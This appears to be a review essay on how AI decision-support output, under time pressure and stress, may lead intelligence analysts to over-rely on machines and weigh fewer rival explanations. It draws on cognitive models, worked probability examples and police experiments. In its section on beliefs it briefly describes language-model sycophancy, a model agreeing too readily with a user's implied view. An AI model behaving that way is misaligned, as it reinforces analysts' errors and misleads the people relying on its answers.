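# Automation bias and confirmation bias in intelligence analysis under stress: how AI-generated evidence can narrow the explanations analysts consider

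## Automation bias, confirmation bias and the work of intelligence analysis

In 2026 the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report, after an analyst's AI chatbot misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The article relayed a CNN story based on anonymous sources. Events like this combine two biases that psychologists have mostly studied separately. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Both could do damage in intelligence analysis, where analysts can rarely look up the answer. They work from fragmentary evidence that fits several explanations, while someone waits for their report.

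An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. Satellite photographs show forty army lorries driving towards a border at night. The army may be preparing an attack, but it may also be running an exercise, relieving a garrison, or moving empty lorries to deceive anyone watching by satellite. The analyst has a decision-support system, which is software that provides alerts, classifications or recommendations but leaves the decision to the user. The system labels the movement "preparation for attack".

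### Relying on a machine too much, too little, or about right

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output more than its accuracy and the other available evidence warrant. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an early definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and names two resulting errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence, as when an analyst reports an attack on the software's advice although the day's file contains a notice of an exercise. The analyst makes an error of omission by never opening the photographs because the software raised no alert.

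*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment where participants wrote prescriptions with software that warned of dangerous ones. Correct advice cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert for a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without any software, which shows that an unaided person could have found many of those errors.

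An analyst can follow a machine into a mistake without being biased. Suppose the software labels such convoys correctly nine times in ten and the analyst, working alone, seven times in ten. Always following the software is then better than never following it, even though one report in ten will be wrong. Such a mistake is automation bias when available evidence should have changed the analyst's answer. Reliance is calibrated when a person follows a system about as often as its accuracy justifies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following earlier work by Lee and See, adds that this means its accuracy in the situation at hand. A system that is right nine times in ten overall may do much worse on night photographs.

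*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) adopts a strict measure of automation bias from an earlier medical review. The measure counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway, but it also excludes everyone who saw the machine's answer before forming a judgment, which may be the usual situation in a busy office.

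The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice. An analyst who remembers last month's false alarm might report the convoy as an exercise even though the label "preparation for attack" is right this time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, since a well-calibrated person has neither tendency. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, apart from trust, people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so a hurried analyst may use a tool without trusting it much.

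Complacency is harder to separate from automation bias, and researchers disagree about whether to separate them. The word usually means that people watch automated channels less closely, which is how *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the work of Parasuraman and Manzey. After two hundred correct labels, the analyst opens fewer of the labelled photographs, which does no harm while the labels stay correct. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably for simplicity. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which resembles complacency, users follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to get. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow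 the system anyway. An intelligence analyst showing the weak form may never think of the exercise, while one showing the strong form has thought of it but accepts the system's output instead.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations. They judge that evidence of this bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. In another study they cite, a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers'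 own.

Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly, and running "reliance drills" that test staff for over-reliance. They also warn that researchers have little data from real use and few long-term studies. The finding about effort probably carries over best to an analyst short of time. But the annotation experiment tested only whether people corrected labels, which is a smaller task than thinking of another explanation.

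### Beliefs, first numbers and the explanations in play

Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. For example, an analyst who expects war searches the files for troop movements but does not check the exercise calendar. The analyst then interprets an ambiguous intercept about "Thursday's start" as a reference to an invasion. A week later, the analyst remembers the fuel deliveries more easily than the report that the soldiers had left their ammunition behind.

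Anchoring, the pull of a first value or answer on later judgment, can lead an analyst to the same conclusion as automation bias or confirmation bias, but through a different mechanism. If software displays "80% likelihood of attack" before an analyst has looked at anything, the analyst might estimate 55%, while a colleague who starts from the photographs estimates 30%. This gap can arise even if neither of them held a prior belief or skipped a file. Experimenters who let people make an estimate before seeing advice often report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 30, sees 80 and ends at 55 has moved 25 points out of 50, a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice was.

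Automation bias and confirmation bias sometimes have opposite effects. When a machine's output contradicts what the analyst believes, automation bias favours accepting the output, while confirmation bias favours ignoring it. Romeo and Conti write that users may over-rely on models that reinforce their views and under-rely on models that would correct them. The two biases can combine when the output matches the analyst's belief. A language model (an AI system that produces text) may produce such output too readily because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with a view the user has expressed or implied. The biases can also combine when the analyst sees the machine's answer first, adopts it as a belief and then seeks to confirm it.

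Two more terms describe how an analyst's reasoning may suffer. The hypothesis set is the explanations a person is weighing at a given moment. If the analyst is weighing attack against exercise, the set has two members, even if a colleague would immediately name the garrison relief as a third. Premature closure is settling on an explanation before examining the available alternatives, as when the analyst decides on "attack" without reading the exercise calendar. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* illustrates an equivalent danger in medicine, though without measuring it. In its example, a usually reliable system makes a confident wrong prediction, and a busy clinician "ceases to consider alternatives".

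Much of an analyst's job is getting rid of bad explanations, so a small set of hypotheses is not a fault in itself. An analyst who checked the calendar, telephoned the attaché and then ruled out the exercise has narrowed the set properly. The worry is that explanations will disappear without anyone having examined them, especially those that were fairly likely or would have had serious consequences if missed.

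### How an assessment is made, and where AI enters

Intelligence work starts with collecting information from satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and public material. Analysts then form possible explanations and weigh them against the evidence. They write a report that states their judgment and how confident they are in it, and a commander or official reads it and decides whether to act. In practice the order is less tidy, since a new intercept can make analysts start again. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) places the core of the work in the middle of this sequence, where analysts form hypotheses, decide between interpretations, assess confidence and bring out dissent.

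US agencies have written rules for this, which McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. After that estimate, Congress required standards of analytic integrity. The resulting directive, ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments. It also calls for an "analysis of alternatives", defined as a "systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events or phenomena". This is the nearest official counterpart to the hypothesis set, but it governs the finished report, so an analyst who settled on an explanation at the start can still add a paragraph on alternatives at the end.

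AI now enters at almost every step:

| Step | What AI supplies |
|---|---|
| Collection | Alerts, translation, sorting of incoming tips |
| Forming explanations | Labels on images, answers to an analyst's questions |
| Weighing evidence | Summaries of reporting |
| Writing the report | Drafts |
| Decision | Nominated targets, suggested courses of action |

Some of these uses are several years old. Fortune (2024) reported that in a 2019 operation the contractor Rhombus Power gave US agencies AI-written summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. The company also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. McMahon lists face and object recognition, the FBI's triage of tips, and a chatbot that the CIA's open-source branch built for its analysts.

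The best-known American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with data from many sensors. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a unit of twenty people using it performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. A smaller unit presumably also has fewer people who could say that a target looks like something else.

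AI use has spread quickly and unevenly. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials told CNN that different parts of government use different tools under different safety standards.

An analyst who has time can check an image label against the image, but a summary takes the place of the reporting it condenses and gives the reader no sign of what it left out. Pfaff argues that generative AI acts even earlier, on how analysts frame a problem, and that it may draw them towards mainstream interpretations. She also says that such models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. If so, the same tool could lead some analysts to consider fewer explanations and others to consider more.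 She argues from experience of the profession and reports no experiment on this point.

### Two effects that are easy to confuse

When an AI system gives a hurried analyst or decision-maker a warning, a summary or a ready explanation, does that person weigh fewer rival explanations than they would in the same time without it? And does the habit of favouring existing beliefs make that reduction larger?

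Following a wrong machine answer and considering too few explanations are separate effects, and either can occur without the other. One analyst may consider all four accounts of the convoy, trust the software's label too much, and report an attack that is not coming. Another may accept a correct label in ten seconds, without considering any alternative, and file a correct report. An experimenter who counts errors will score the second analyst as a success, although the same habit may lead to a wrong report next week.

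Most studies count errors or changes of answer. In a typical experiment, by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design directly measures how far advice moves people, but not how many explanations they had in mind. An experimenter who wanted to measure that would have to ask participants to list their explanations, record which evidence they opened, and compare them with people who had the same amount of time but no machine advice.

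The two effects are partly connected. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues as saying that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information. People who look at less evidence will plausibly come across fewer explanations. But searching for evidence and generating explanations are separate activities, and someone can think of an explanation such as the garrison relief without opening another file.

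Few studies measure narrowing directly, so the case has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Theory can explain how a machine's answer might crowd out alternatives and what we should observe if it does. Experiments on stress and time pressure come closer to counting what people consider, but they usually don't involve AI. Experiments with working analysts have the right participants, and some test Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure for scoring evidence against every rival explanation, but these usually don't involve AI either. Experiments with automated aids and language models are good at showing whether advice caused people to change their answers, but most of their participants are students, clinicians or members of the public.

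Inquiries into past crises, and press accounts of the failures of 2026, examine decisions with real stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. They can establish that something happened, but not how often it happens or what the same crew would have concluded without the machine. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the neglected explanation easier to see than it was at the time. Interviews and war games reach officials whom no psychologist could recruit for a laboratory, but they rely on what people say about themselves or do when no lives are at risk. Trials of remedies come closest to practical use, because they can test whether analysts who write down explanations before seeing the machine's answer end up with more of them, and whether the extra ones were worth having.

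## Theory: how a machine's answer can reduce the explanations an analyst weighs

Suppose an informant reports that a freighter is carrying crates of precision metal parts to a buyer with army connections. The crates might hold weapon parts, ordinary tools, or dual-use machinery, such as lathes that can make either car axles or missile casings. The analyst has twenty minutes and a decision-support system that displays "weapon parts". Several psychological theories imply that this label could lead the analyst to consider fewer explanations than they would have in the same time without it. Most of these theories were not developed with machines in mind, so applying them to a machine's answer is partly an inference.

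### How explanations come to mind

*Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment* (Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, 2008) introduced HyGene, a computer model of how people think of explanations and judge them. The paper's examples included doctors diagnosing a disease and auditors looking for the source of an accounting error. *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* (Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio, 2014) counted intelligence analysis among the professions that depend on the same process.

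*Data Acquisition Dynamics and Hypothesis Generation*, by Lange, Thomas and Davelaar, describes how evidence brings explanations to mind in the HyGene model. The model compares the evidence with every past case in memory and combines the cases that match well enough into a composite case, called a probe. It then compares the probe with each known type of explanation. An explanation's chance of retrieval is its activation (how strongly the probe matches it) as a share of the total activation across all explanations. Retrieved explanations enter the "Set of Leading Contenders", which corresponds closely to the hypothesis set. Working memory limits this set to a few explanations, and to fewer when a second task takes up attention. The person judges the probability of each contender relative to the others, and the contenders also guide the search for more evidence.

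Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, list the model's settings, some of which fit a hurried analyst well. One setting stops retrieval after a given number of failed attempts to find anything new, and a lower number can represent time pressure or lack of effort. Another limits how many explanations a person can hold at once, set at two or four in their simulations. A third is the threshold an explanation must meet to be considered, which starts at zero and then depends on how active the explanations already under consideration are.

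The label "weapon parts" could interfere at each of these points. It may remind the analyst of old smuggling cases more readily than of old shipments of lathes. It may take up one of the few places for explanations even though the analyst didn't retrieve it from memory. If it arrives first and with high activation, it could raise the threshold too high for the dual-use machinery explanation to be considered. An analyst who already has a plausible answer may also stop searching sooner. Much of this could happen even if the analyst distrusts the machine.

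A simplified calculation shows why haste matters. Suppose the activations are 2 for weapon parts, 5 for dual-use machinery and 3 for tools, and the chance of retrieving each explanation is proportional to its activation. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of producing dual-use machinery, and after three attempts the analyst has a 12.5% chance of having missed it. If the label triples the activation of weapon parts to 6, the chance per attempt falls to 5 in 14, and the chance of missing dual-use machinery after three attempts rises to about 27%. With ten attempts, the analyst would miss it about 1% of the time even with the label on the screen.

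The timing of a machine's answer may also affect its influence. Lange and colleagues taught 72 participants to diagnose invented diseases, then showed them a patient's four symptoms one at a time. Only one symptom pointed to a particular disease, and the later it appeared, the more often participants named that disease. Similarly, an alert that arrives just before a report is due could have more influence than the same alert earlier in the day. Their version of the model predicts that early information gains an advantage when items arrive very quickly, but their second experiment found no significant overall effect of speed.

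HyGene also gives some reason for optimism. Sprenger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to think of probable alternatives before improbable ones. *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation* reported something similar in physicians, whose diagnoses reflected how common the diseases were and who showed little sign of neglecting base rates. An experienced customs analyst should therefore think of dual-use machinery without help. The label is more dangerous when the neglected explanation is common in the world but rare in the analyst's own experience, or when the software has only two categories, "weapons" and "civilian", and dual-use machinery fits neither.

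People also invent explanations they have never encountered, so memory alone can't account for the explanations they consider. *Option generation in decision making* reviews studies in which fluency at producing ideas predicted how many options people generated in complex problems, while expertise in the subject usually made no significant difference. A language model could help by suggesting an explanation absent from the analyst's memory. But if it suggested ten, the analyst would still have trouble comparing more than a few at once.

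### What a missing explanation does to the odds

HyGene takes its rule for judging probability from support theory, the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. A person compares the strength of the evidence for an explanation, *s*, with its strength for the alternatives:

p(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(alternatives in mind)]

If an analyst never thinks of an alternative, it is left out of the total against which each explanation is weighed, so every explanation the analyst does consider looks more probable than it should.

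Before the informant's report, the analyst's probabilities for the freighter's cargo are 0.02 for weapon parts, 0.18 for dual-use machinery and 0.80 for ordinary tools. Of 1,000 similar freighters, 20 would carry weapon parts, 180 dual-use machinery and 800 ordinary tools. The analyst also has to estimate how likely such a report would be for each cargo. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for weapon parts, 0.6 for dual-use machinery, which looks much the same to an informant, and 0.1 for ordinary tools. The analyst would then receive such a report for 18 of the weapons ships, 108 of the dual-use ships and 80 of the tool ships, 206 in all. Weapon parts account for 18 of the 206, or about 9%.

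Two mistakes can change that answer. The analyst might forget dual-use machinery, which removes 108 ships from the total and leaves 18 weapons ships out of 98, or 18%. The analyst might also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the analyst asks a language model about the freighter, and it replies that the ship is carrying precision parts to a military buyer. The reply only restates the informant's report, but the analyst treats it as a second, independent source and multiplies by the likelihoods again. That leaves 16.2 weapons ships, 64.8 dual-use ships and 8 tool ships, so weapon parts again come to 18%.

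| Explanations weighed | Times the report counts | Weapon parts out of total | Probability of weapon parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Once | 18 of 206 | 9% |
| Weapon parts and tools | Once | 18 of 98 | 18% |
| All three | Twice | 16.2 of 89 | 18% |
| Weapon parts and tools | Twice | 16.2 of 24.2 | 67% |

Each mistake alone doubles the probability of weapon parts, but together they multiply it by more than seven. The report favours weapon parts over tools by nine to one, but over dual-use machinery by only three to two. If the analyst is still considering dual-use machinery, repeating the evidence mostly raises the probability of that explanation, from 52% to 73%. Without that explanation, the repetition again favours weapon parts over tools by nine to one. A commander who would board the ship if the probability of weapon parts were above 50% would do so only if the analyst had made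 both mistakes.

An AI reply that only paraphrases the report adds no evidence for any of the three explanations. For a given cargo, the joint probability of the report and the reply is the probability of the report multiplied by the probability of the reply given both the report and the cargo. A model that only paraphrases would give the same reply whatever was in the crates, so the second factor is equal for all three explanations and cancels out when the analyst compares them. If the model had also used a satellite photograph of the loading dock, its reply would deserve some weight of its own. The analyst therefore needs to know which sources the model used, and can't tell that from how fluent the reply is.

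Considering fewer explanations does not always make an analyst more suspicious. If the analyst counts the report once but forgets dual-use machinery, the probability of ordinary tools also rises, from 39% to 82%, and the analyst might let the ship pass without a second look. Forgetting an explanation can also have little effect. If only 20 of the 1,000 freighters carried dual-use machinery and 960 carried tools, leaving out that machinery would raise the probability of weapon parts from 14% to 16%.

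Sprenger and colleagues tested whether distraction inflates probability judgments. In their first experiment, 167 participants learned how often customers at an imaginary diner ordered each of eight dishes, then judged the probability of each order while remembering a string of letters. The eight probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to about 262% with one letter to remember and 272% with eight. Distraction raised the total slightly, but most of the excess was already there with one letter. Being asked about one explanation at a time may inflate its probability more than distraction does, and a machine that displays "weapon parts" encourages an analyst to consider that explanation on its own.

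In a third experiment, people who learned the material while distracted later gave higher probabilities than those who learned it without distraction. HyGene predicted lower ones, because distraction would weaken their memories of the explanation being judged. The number of alternatives people could generate fully accounted for the effect, so the result counts against HyGene's treatment of learning but supports the idea that people overrate an explanation when they can think of few alternatives.

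### Evidence that drops out of view

An analyst can also miss an explanation because they don't notice the evidence for it. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. People keep using central, immediately relevant cues but use fewer peripheral ones, which he described as occasionally or partially relevant. On this theory, some arousal can help because people stop using irrelevant details first. It becomes harmful when a task needs many cues and the person starts to miss those too.

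Screen design affects which cues are central. If the label "weapon parts" appears in red in the middle of the screen, the record of the buyer's earlier orders for lathes may become peripheral because it is two clicks away. A frightened analyst would then focus on the label and overlook the record. If the lathe orders were in the middle instead, the same tendency to focus on central cues could keep the analyst considering the dual-use explanation.

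Easterbrook's theory is that stress reduces the cues a person uses, which does not by itself mean that the person considers fewer explanations. In HyGene, each cue is a reminder of past cases, so an analyst who loses the lathe orders loses the best reminder of dual-use machinery and may not consider it. But losing a cue can also leave more explanations plausible. "Metal parts" fits all three cargoes about equally well, whereas "precision parts for an army buyer" makes ordinary tools unlikely. How stress affects the set of explanations therefore depends on which cues the analyst loses.

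The explanations an analyst already has in mind also affect the search for information. Buttaccio, Lange and colleagues (2015), in *Using a model of hypothesis generation to predict eye movements*, used HyGene to predict where people look when they search a display. *Memory Theoretic Account of Human Information Foraging*, a thesis on how people search for information, argues that early hypotheses influence which sources seem valuable and when stopping seems worthwhile. If that is right, a machine's label could produce something very like confirmation bias even in an analyst who has no wish to defend a particular belief.

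In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) propose that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias comes from a positive test strategy, in which people examine cases where they expect to find the property in question. The standard example is an experiment by Peter Wason, who told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and proposed sets such as 6, 8, 10. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so every such test came back positive. Only a set that didn't increase by 2, such as 2, 4, 7, could have exposed the mistake.

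Positive tests can expose a guess that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. Suppose an analyst thinks a trading firm ships weapon parts only through its northern port, when it ships them through all its ports. Inspecting more northern shipments will keep confirming the theory. If the analyst instead thinks all the firm's shipments contain weapon parts, when only the northern ones do, inspecting shipments at random will soon turn up one without any.

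Klayman and Ha therefore defend the strategy as a good general rule. It works especially well when the thing being sought is rare. For example, 20 of 1,000 ships might carry weapon parts, and software might flag 20 ships but be right about only ten. An inspector who opens a flagged ship then has a 50% chance of finding a software error. Opening an unflagged ship gives about a 1% chance, because only ten of the 980 unflagged ships carry parts. An inspector with time for only a few inspections should check flagged ships, even though this will never reveal the ships the software missed.

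Competing explanations for a single freighter's cargo often predict the same evidence. An analyst who has read "weapon parts" may look for hardened steel, vague paperwork and a military buyer. All three could also turn up with dual-use machinery, so finding them does little to show which explanation is right. Klayman and Ha think that people fall back on positive tests when they lack specific information about the task or when the mental demands are high, and both conditions apply to a hurried analyst.

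Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed Wason's task by naming both kinds of number set, DAX for those that fitted the rule and MED for the rest, and many more participants solved it. Participants made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and tested each with sets they expected to fit it. A decision-support system that displayed "weapon parts or dual-use machinery" might work the same way, because an analyst looking for signs of each would find evidence that distinguishes them.

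### Wanting an answer

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski added a motive, the need for closure, which is the desire for any definite answer over uncertainty. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others. Time pressure, noise and fatigue increase it, and it falls when people expect to justify their reasoning or fear the consequences of a mistake. It leads people to "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze" on it, which is close to a definition of premature closure.

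A machine's answer is easy to seize on because it is quick, definite and already in words. An analyst who reads "weapon parts" after ten hours on shift can immediately stop feeling uncertain. But if the analyst has already concluded that the objects are ordinary tools, the need for closure should make the label less persuasive, because accepting it would mean reopening the question. The same deadline could therefore produce automation bias in an analyst who consults the system first and algorithm aversion in a colleague who consults it last.

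High stakes could raise or lower the need for closure, and the theory does not predict which. A possible boarding makes the analyst tense and short of time, which should increase the need, but it also means an error would have serious consequences, which should reduce it.

### Attention to a machine that is usually right

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and traces both to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Shifting attention away from a reliable system is sensible at first. But people tend to shift more away the longer the system runs without a failure, and they shift some back when they notice one.

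On this account, the label on the freighter matters less than the long run of correct labels before it, from which the analyst has learned that checking rarely finds an error. When the system labels this cargo wrongly, the analyst is reading about another ship and never opens the record of lathe orders. If the system raises no alert about the freighter, the effect can be even larger, because the analyst may see nothing to explain and so form no explanations at all.

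Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss people who look at the contrary evidence and still follow the wrong advice, apparently because they pay too little attention to the evidence to take it in. Such cases fall between the weak and strong forms of automation bias in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, since the person has consulted the evidence but does not really know it. Researchers would have trouble detecting these cases, because a record of mouse clicks would show that the analyst opened the file on the lathes but not whether the analyst took in its contents.

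How much of the work the machine does should matter too. According to slides NASA hosts online, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The message "Look at this freighter" directs the analyst's attention but leaves the explanations to the analyst, whereas "weapon parts" supplies an explanation. The second message saves more time when it is correct, and that saving is the basis of a serious objection to calling reliance a bias.

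### When following the machine is the better choice

An analyst who always follows an accurate system can get more answers right than one who checks every label. Suppose 90 of every 100 labels are correct. The first analyst gets 90 right. If the second corrects five of the ten wrong labels but mistakenly overturns nine of the 90 correct ones, that analyst gets 86 right.

In general, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong labels that a check corrects, and *f* the share of its right labels that a check overturns. Checking produces more correct answers than following only if

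(1 − a) × c > a × f

If a system's labels are 90% accurate, checking them improves accuracy only if the analyst is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the analyst must be more than ninety-nine times as likely. With the 90% system, an analyst who corrected 60% of the wrong labels and overturned only 3% of the right ones would get about 93 answers out of 100 correct, compared with 90 from accepting every label, and should check whenever time allows. Two analysts who differ in how well they spot errors may therefore have good reason to treat the same system differently.

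Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose boarding an innocent ship does 100 units of harm and letting a guilty one pass does 10. If 90 of 100 "weapon parts" alerts are correct, following every alert leads to ten wrongful boardings and 1,000 units of harm. The careful colleague, who checks the alerts, gets only 86 answers right, but the five wrongful boardings and nine missed cargoes do 590 units of harm. Checking is therefore the better policy even though it lowers accuracy, as long as the time it takes does less than 410 units of harm.

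Even accurate software can be wrong in most of its alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose the software correctly classifies 90% of ships with weapon parts and 90% of ships without them. If 2% of ships carry weapon parts, then in 1,000 ships it will flag 18 of the 20 that carry them and 98 of the 980 that don't. Only 18 of those 116 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. An analyst who accepts each alert because "the system is right nine times in ten" is relying on it far too much, although its "no weapons" labels are nearly always correct.

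A mistake made on a machine's advice is weak evidence of bias. To show bias, a researcher must establish three things. First, the analyst could have found contrary evidence with a justifiable amount of effort. Second, using such evidence would improve decisions across similar cases, since almost any single error looks avoidable afterwards. Third, the analyst gave the output more weight than its accuracy justified for that type of label and material. The rate at which people followed wrong advice is not enough to show bias, because someone who always follows a good system makes the same errors.

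The defence is weaker for organisations than for individuals. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at the start and three analysts each follow the same 90% accurate system. Each analyst acts reasonably, but their matching reports all repeat one machine's opinion, so the probability that they are right is still 90%. A commander who took the reports for independent judgments would multiply three odds of nine to one, get 729 to one, and feel almost certain. Three analysts who are each right only 70% of the time, but who reach the same answer independently, justify a probability of about 93%. By relying on the same system, the analysts deprive the commander of independent opinions, and the commander may have no way of knowing it.

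### Predictions that separate the theories

All these accounts imply that a hurried analyst will follow a machine more often. This is true even of the rational account, because under a deadline, time spent checking leaves less time for other work. Experimenters therefore have to vary something other than the deadline to tell the accounts apart.

Researchers could give participants a dull memory task that occupies the mind without causing fear. HyGene predicts that participants will consider fewer hypotheses even if all the evidence stays on the screen, and that a written list of explanations will partly offset this. If participants are instead alarmed but have nothing extra to remember, Easterbrook's theory predicts that they will miss evidence at the edges of the display, and that moving it to the centre will help more than a written list.

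Klayman and Ha's account applies even without stress. It predicts that participants who see one label will look for evidence that fits it, even if they can name all three cargoes when asked. If the display names two explanations, it predicts that they will test both and find the differences sooner. An experimenter who counted only the explanations participants could name would miss this effect.

According to the need-for-closure account, participants under pressure should follow the label more than relaxed participants do if they see it before forming a view, and less if they see it after forming a contrary view. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, reliance depends mainly on the machine's record. Reliance should grow over a long run of correct labels, particularly when other work competes for attention, and drop after a failure that the participant notices. A label from a system with no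 history should have much less effect, although under HyGene it could still act as a reminder.

If experimenters make the system less accurate, checking easier or mistakes more serious, and tell participants so, participants who rely on the system rationally should check more. Those who still accept the label when the benefit of a ten-second check would clearly outweigh the effort are showing a bias, whichever mechanism produces it.

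## Experiments on stress, time pressure and the search for explanations

Stress can make people settle on an answer before they have considered all the alternatives, even without a deadline. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer and tracked how they went through the possible answers. Some worked under a threat of electric shock that they could control, some under a threat they couldn't control, and some under no threat. None had a deadline. The threatened students more often answered before considering every alternative, and they moved between alternatives less systematically. Control over the threat made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was also related to whether they answered correctly.

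This is a very simple form of premature closure, and a shortage of time can't explain it. But Keinan supplied all the alternatives, while an analyst looking at a convoy or a freighter has to think of them first.

### How many explanations police officers produce

Police investigators have to think of their own explanations, and two experiments have measured how many they produce. In *The effects of subjective time pressure and individual differences on hypotheses generation*, Alison, Doran and colleagues (2013) had 76 police officers work through a rape investigation on a computer. They told 35 of the officers that they would get less time than their colleagues, although everyone got the same amount. The officers who believed they had less time produced fewer hypotheses. Experience did not prevent this drop, but officers who tended to feel that time was passing slowly kept producing hypotheses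 despite the warning.

Kim, Alison and Christiansen (2020), in *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure*, used the same method with 133 Korean detectives, of whom 66 received the warning. The warned group again produced fewer hypotheses. Their hypotheses were also worse by criteria that expert detectives had set, so the pressure did not just eliminate weak ideas. Pressure reduced the number of hypotheses less among detectives with a low need for closure, as Kruglanski's theory would predict. Experience did help in this study, since the quality of the most experienced detectives' hypotheses suffered least.

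These two studies come closer than most to measuring the hypothesis set. But they count only the explanations officers wrote down, and someone in a hurry may think of an explanation without recording it. The warning may also have changed what officers thought the task required. Still, a similar effect appears in a task where nobody writes a list. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded* (2023) tested people on Raven's matrices, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and found that time pressure lowered accuracy from the first puzzle, even when the limit was long enough for virtually everyone to finish. Feeling hurried apparently harms reasoning even when people have enough time.

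Time pressure can make people less confident in their answers. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, an experiment from 2020, participants looked up answers to clinical questions under different time limits. Reducing the pressure from high to low raised their confidence in their answers by 46% and lowered their reported stress by 42%. A hurried analyst might therefore consider too few explanations but know that the analysis is unreliable. A commander can take that doubt into account only if the analyst includes it in the report.

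### Evidence against the first suspicion

Time pressure can also stop people from changing their minds. Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag gave Swedish criminal investigators the early findings of a homicide case and asked how likely the main suspect was to be guilty. The investigators then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted the suspicion, and rated the likelihood of guilt again. Those with enough time adjusted their view to fit the statement, while those under time pressure kept their original view whichever statement they read.

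The hurried investigators did not become more suspicious when the witness supported their suspicion, so their behaviour looks more like Kruglanski's "freezing" than one-sided reading. But the experiment also found one-sided reading. Ask's doctoral thesis (2006), which covers this study of 49 investigators, reports that they considered the witness who contradicted their suspicion less reliable, although both witnesses had the same background and had seen events under the same conditions.

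A workplace that values speed may have a similar effect even without deadlines. Rebelius (2011), in *Investigator bias*, had 104 experienced investigators read a description of police work that stressed either efficiency or thoroughness. Those who read about efficiency then processed a criminal case faster and less deeply, which made them less open to a witness statement at the end of the file. They were not aware of the influence. In a second study, 117 police trainees rated evidence against their suspicion as less reliable than evidence for it, and the gap was wider for witness statements than for DNA or photographs. Rebelius attributes the difference between evidence types to "elasticity", the room each type leaves for interpretation. An informant's report about a freighter also leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

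Different kinds of stress have different effects. Ask also had 61 police officers recall an event at work that had made them angry or sad, and then judge a suspect in an assault case. On a nine-point scale of probable guilt, sad officers averaged 7.4 after an incriminating statement and 5.4 after an exonerating one. Angry officers averaged 6.7 and 6.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An analyst saddened by reports of casualties may thus read the next report carefully, while an angry colleague may hardly take it in.

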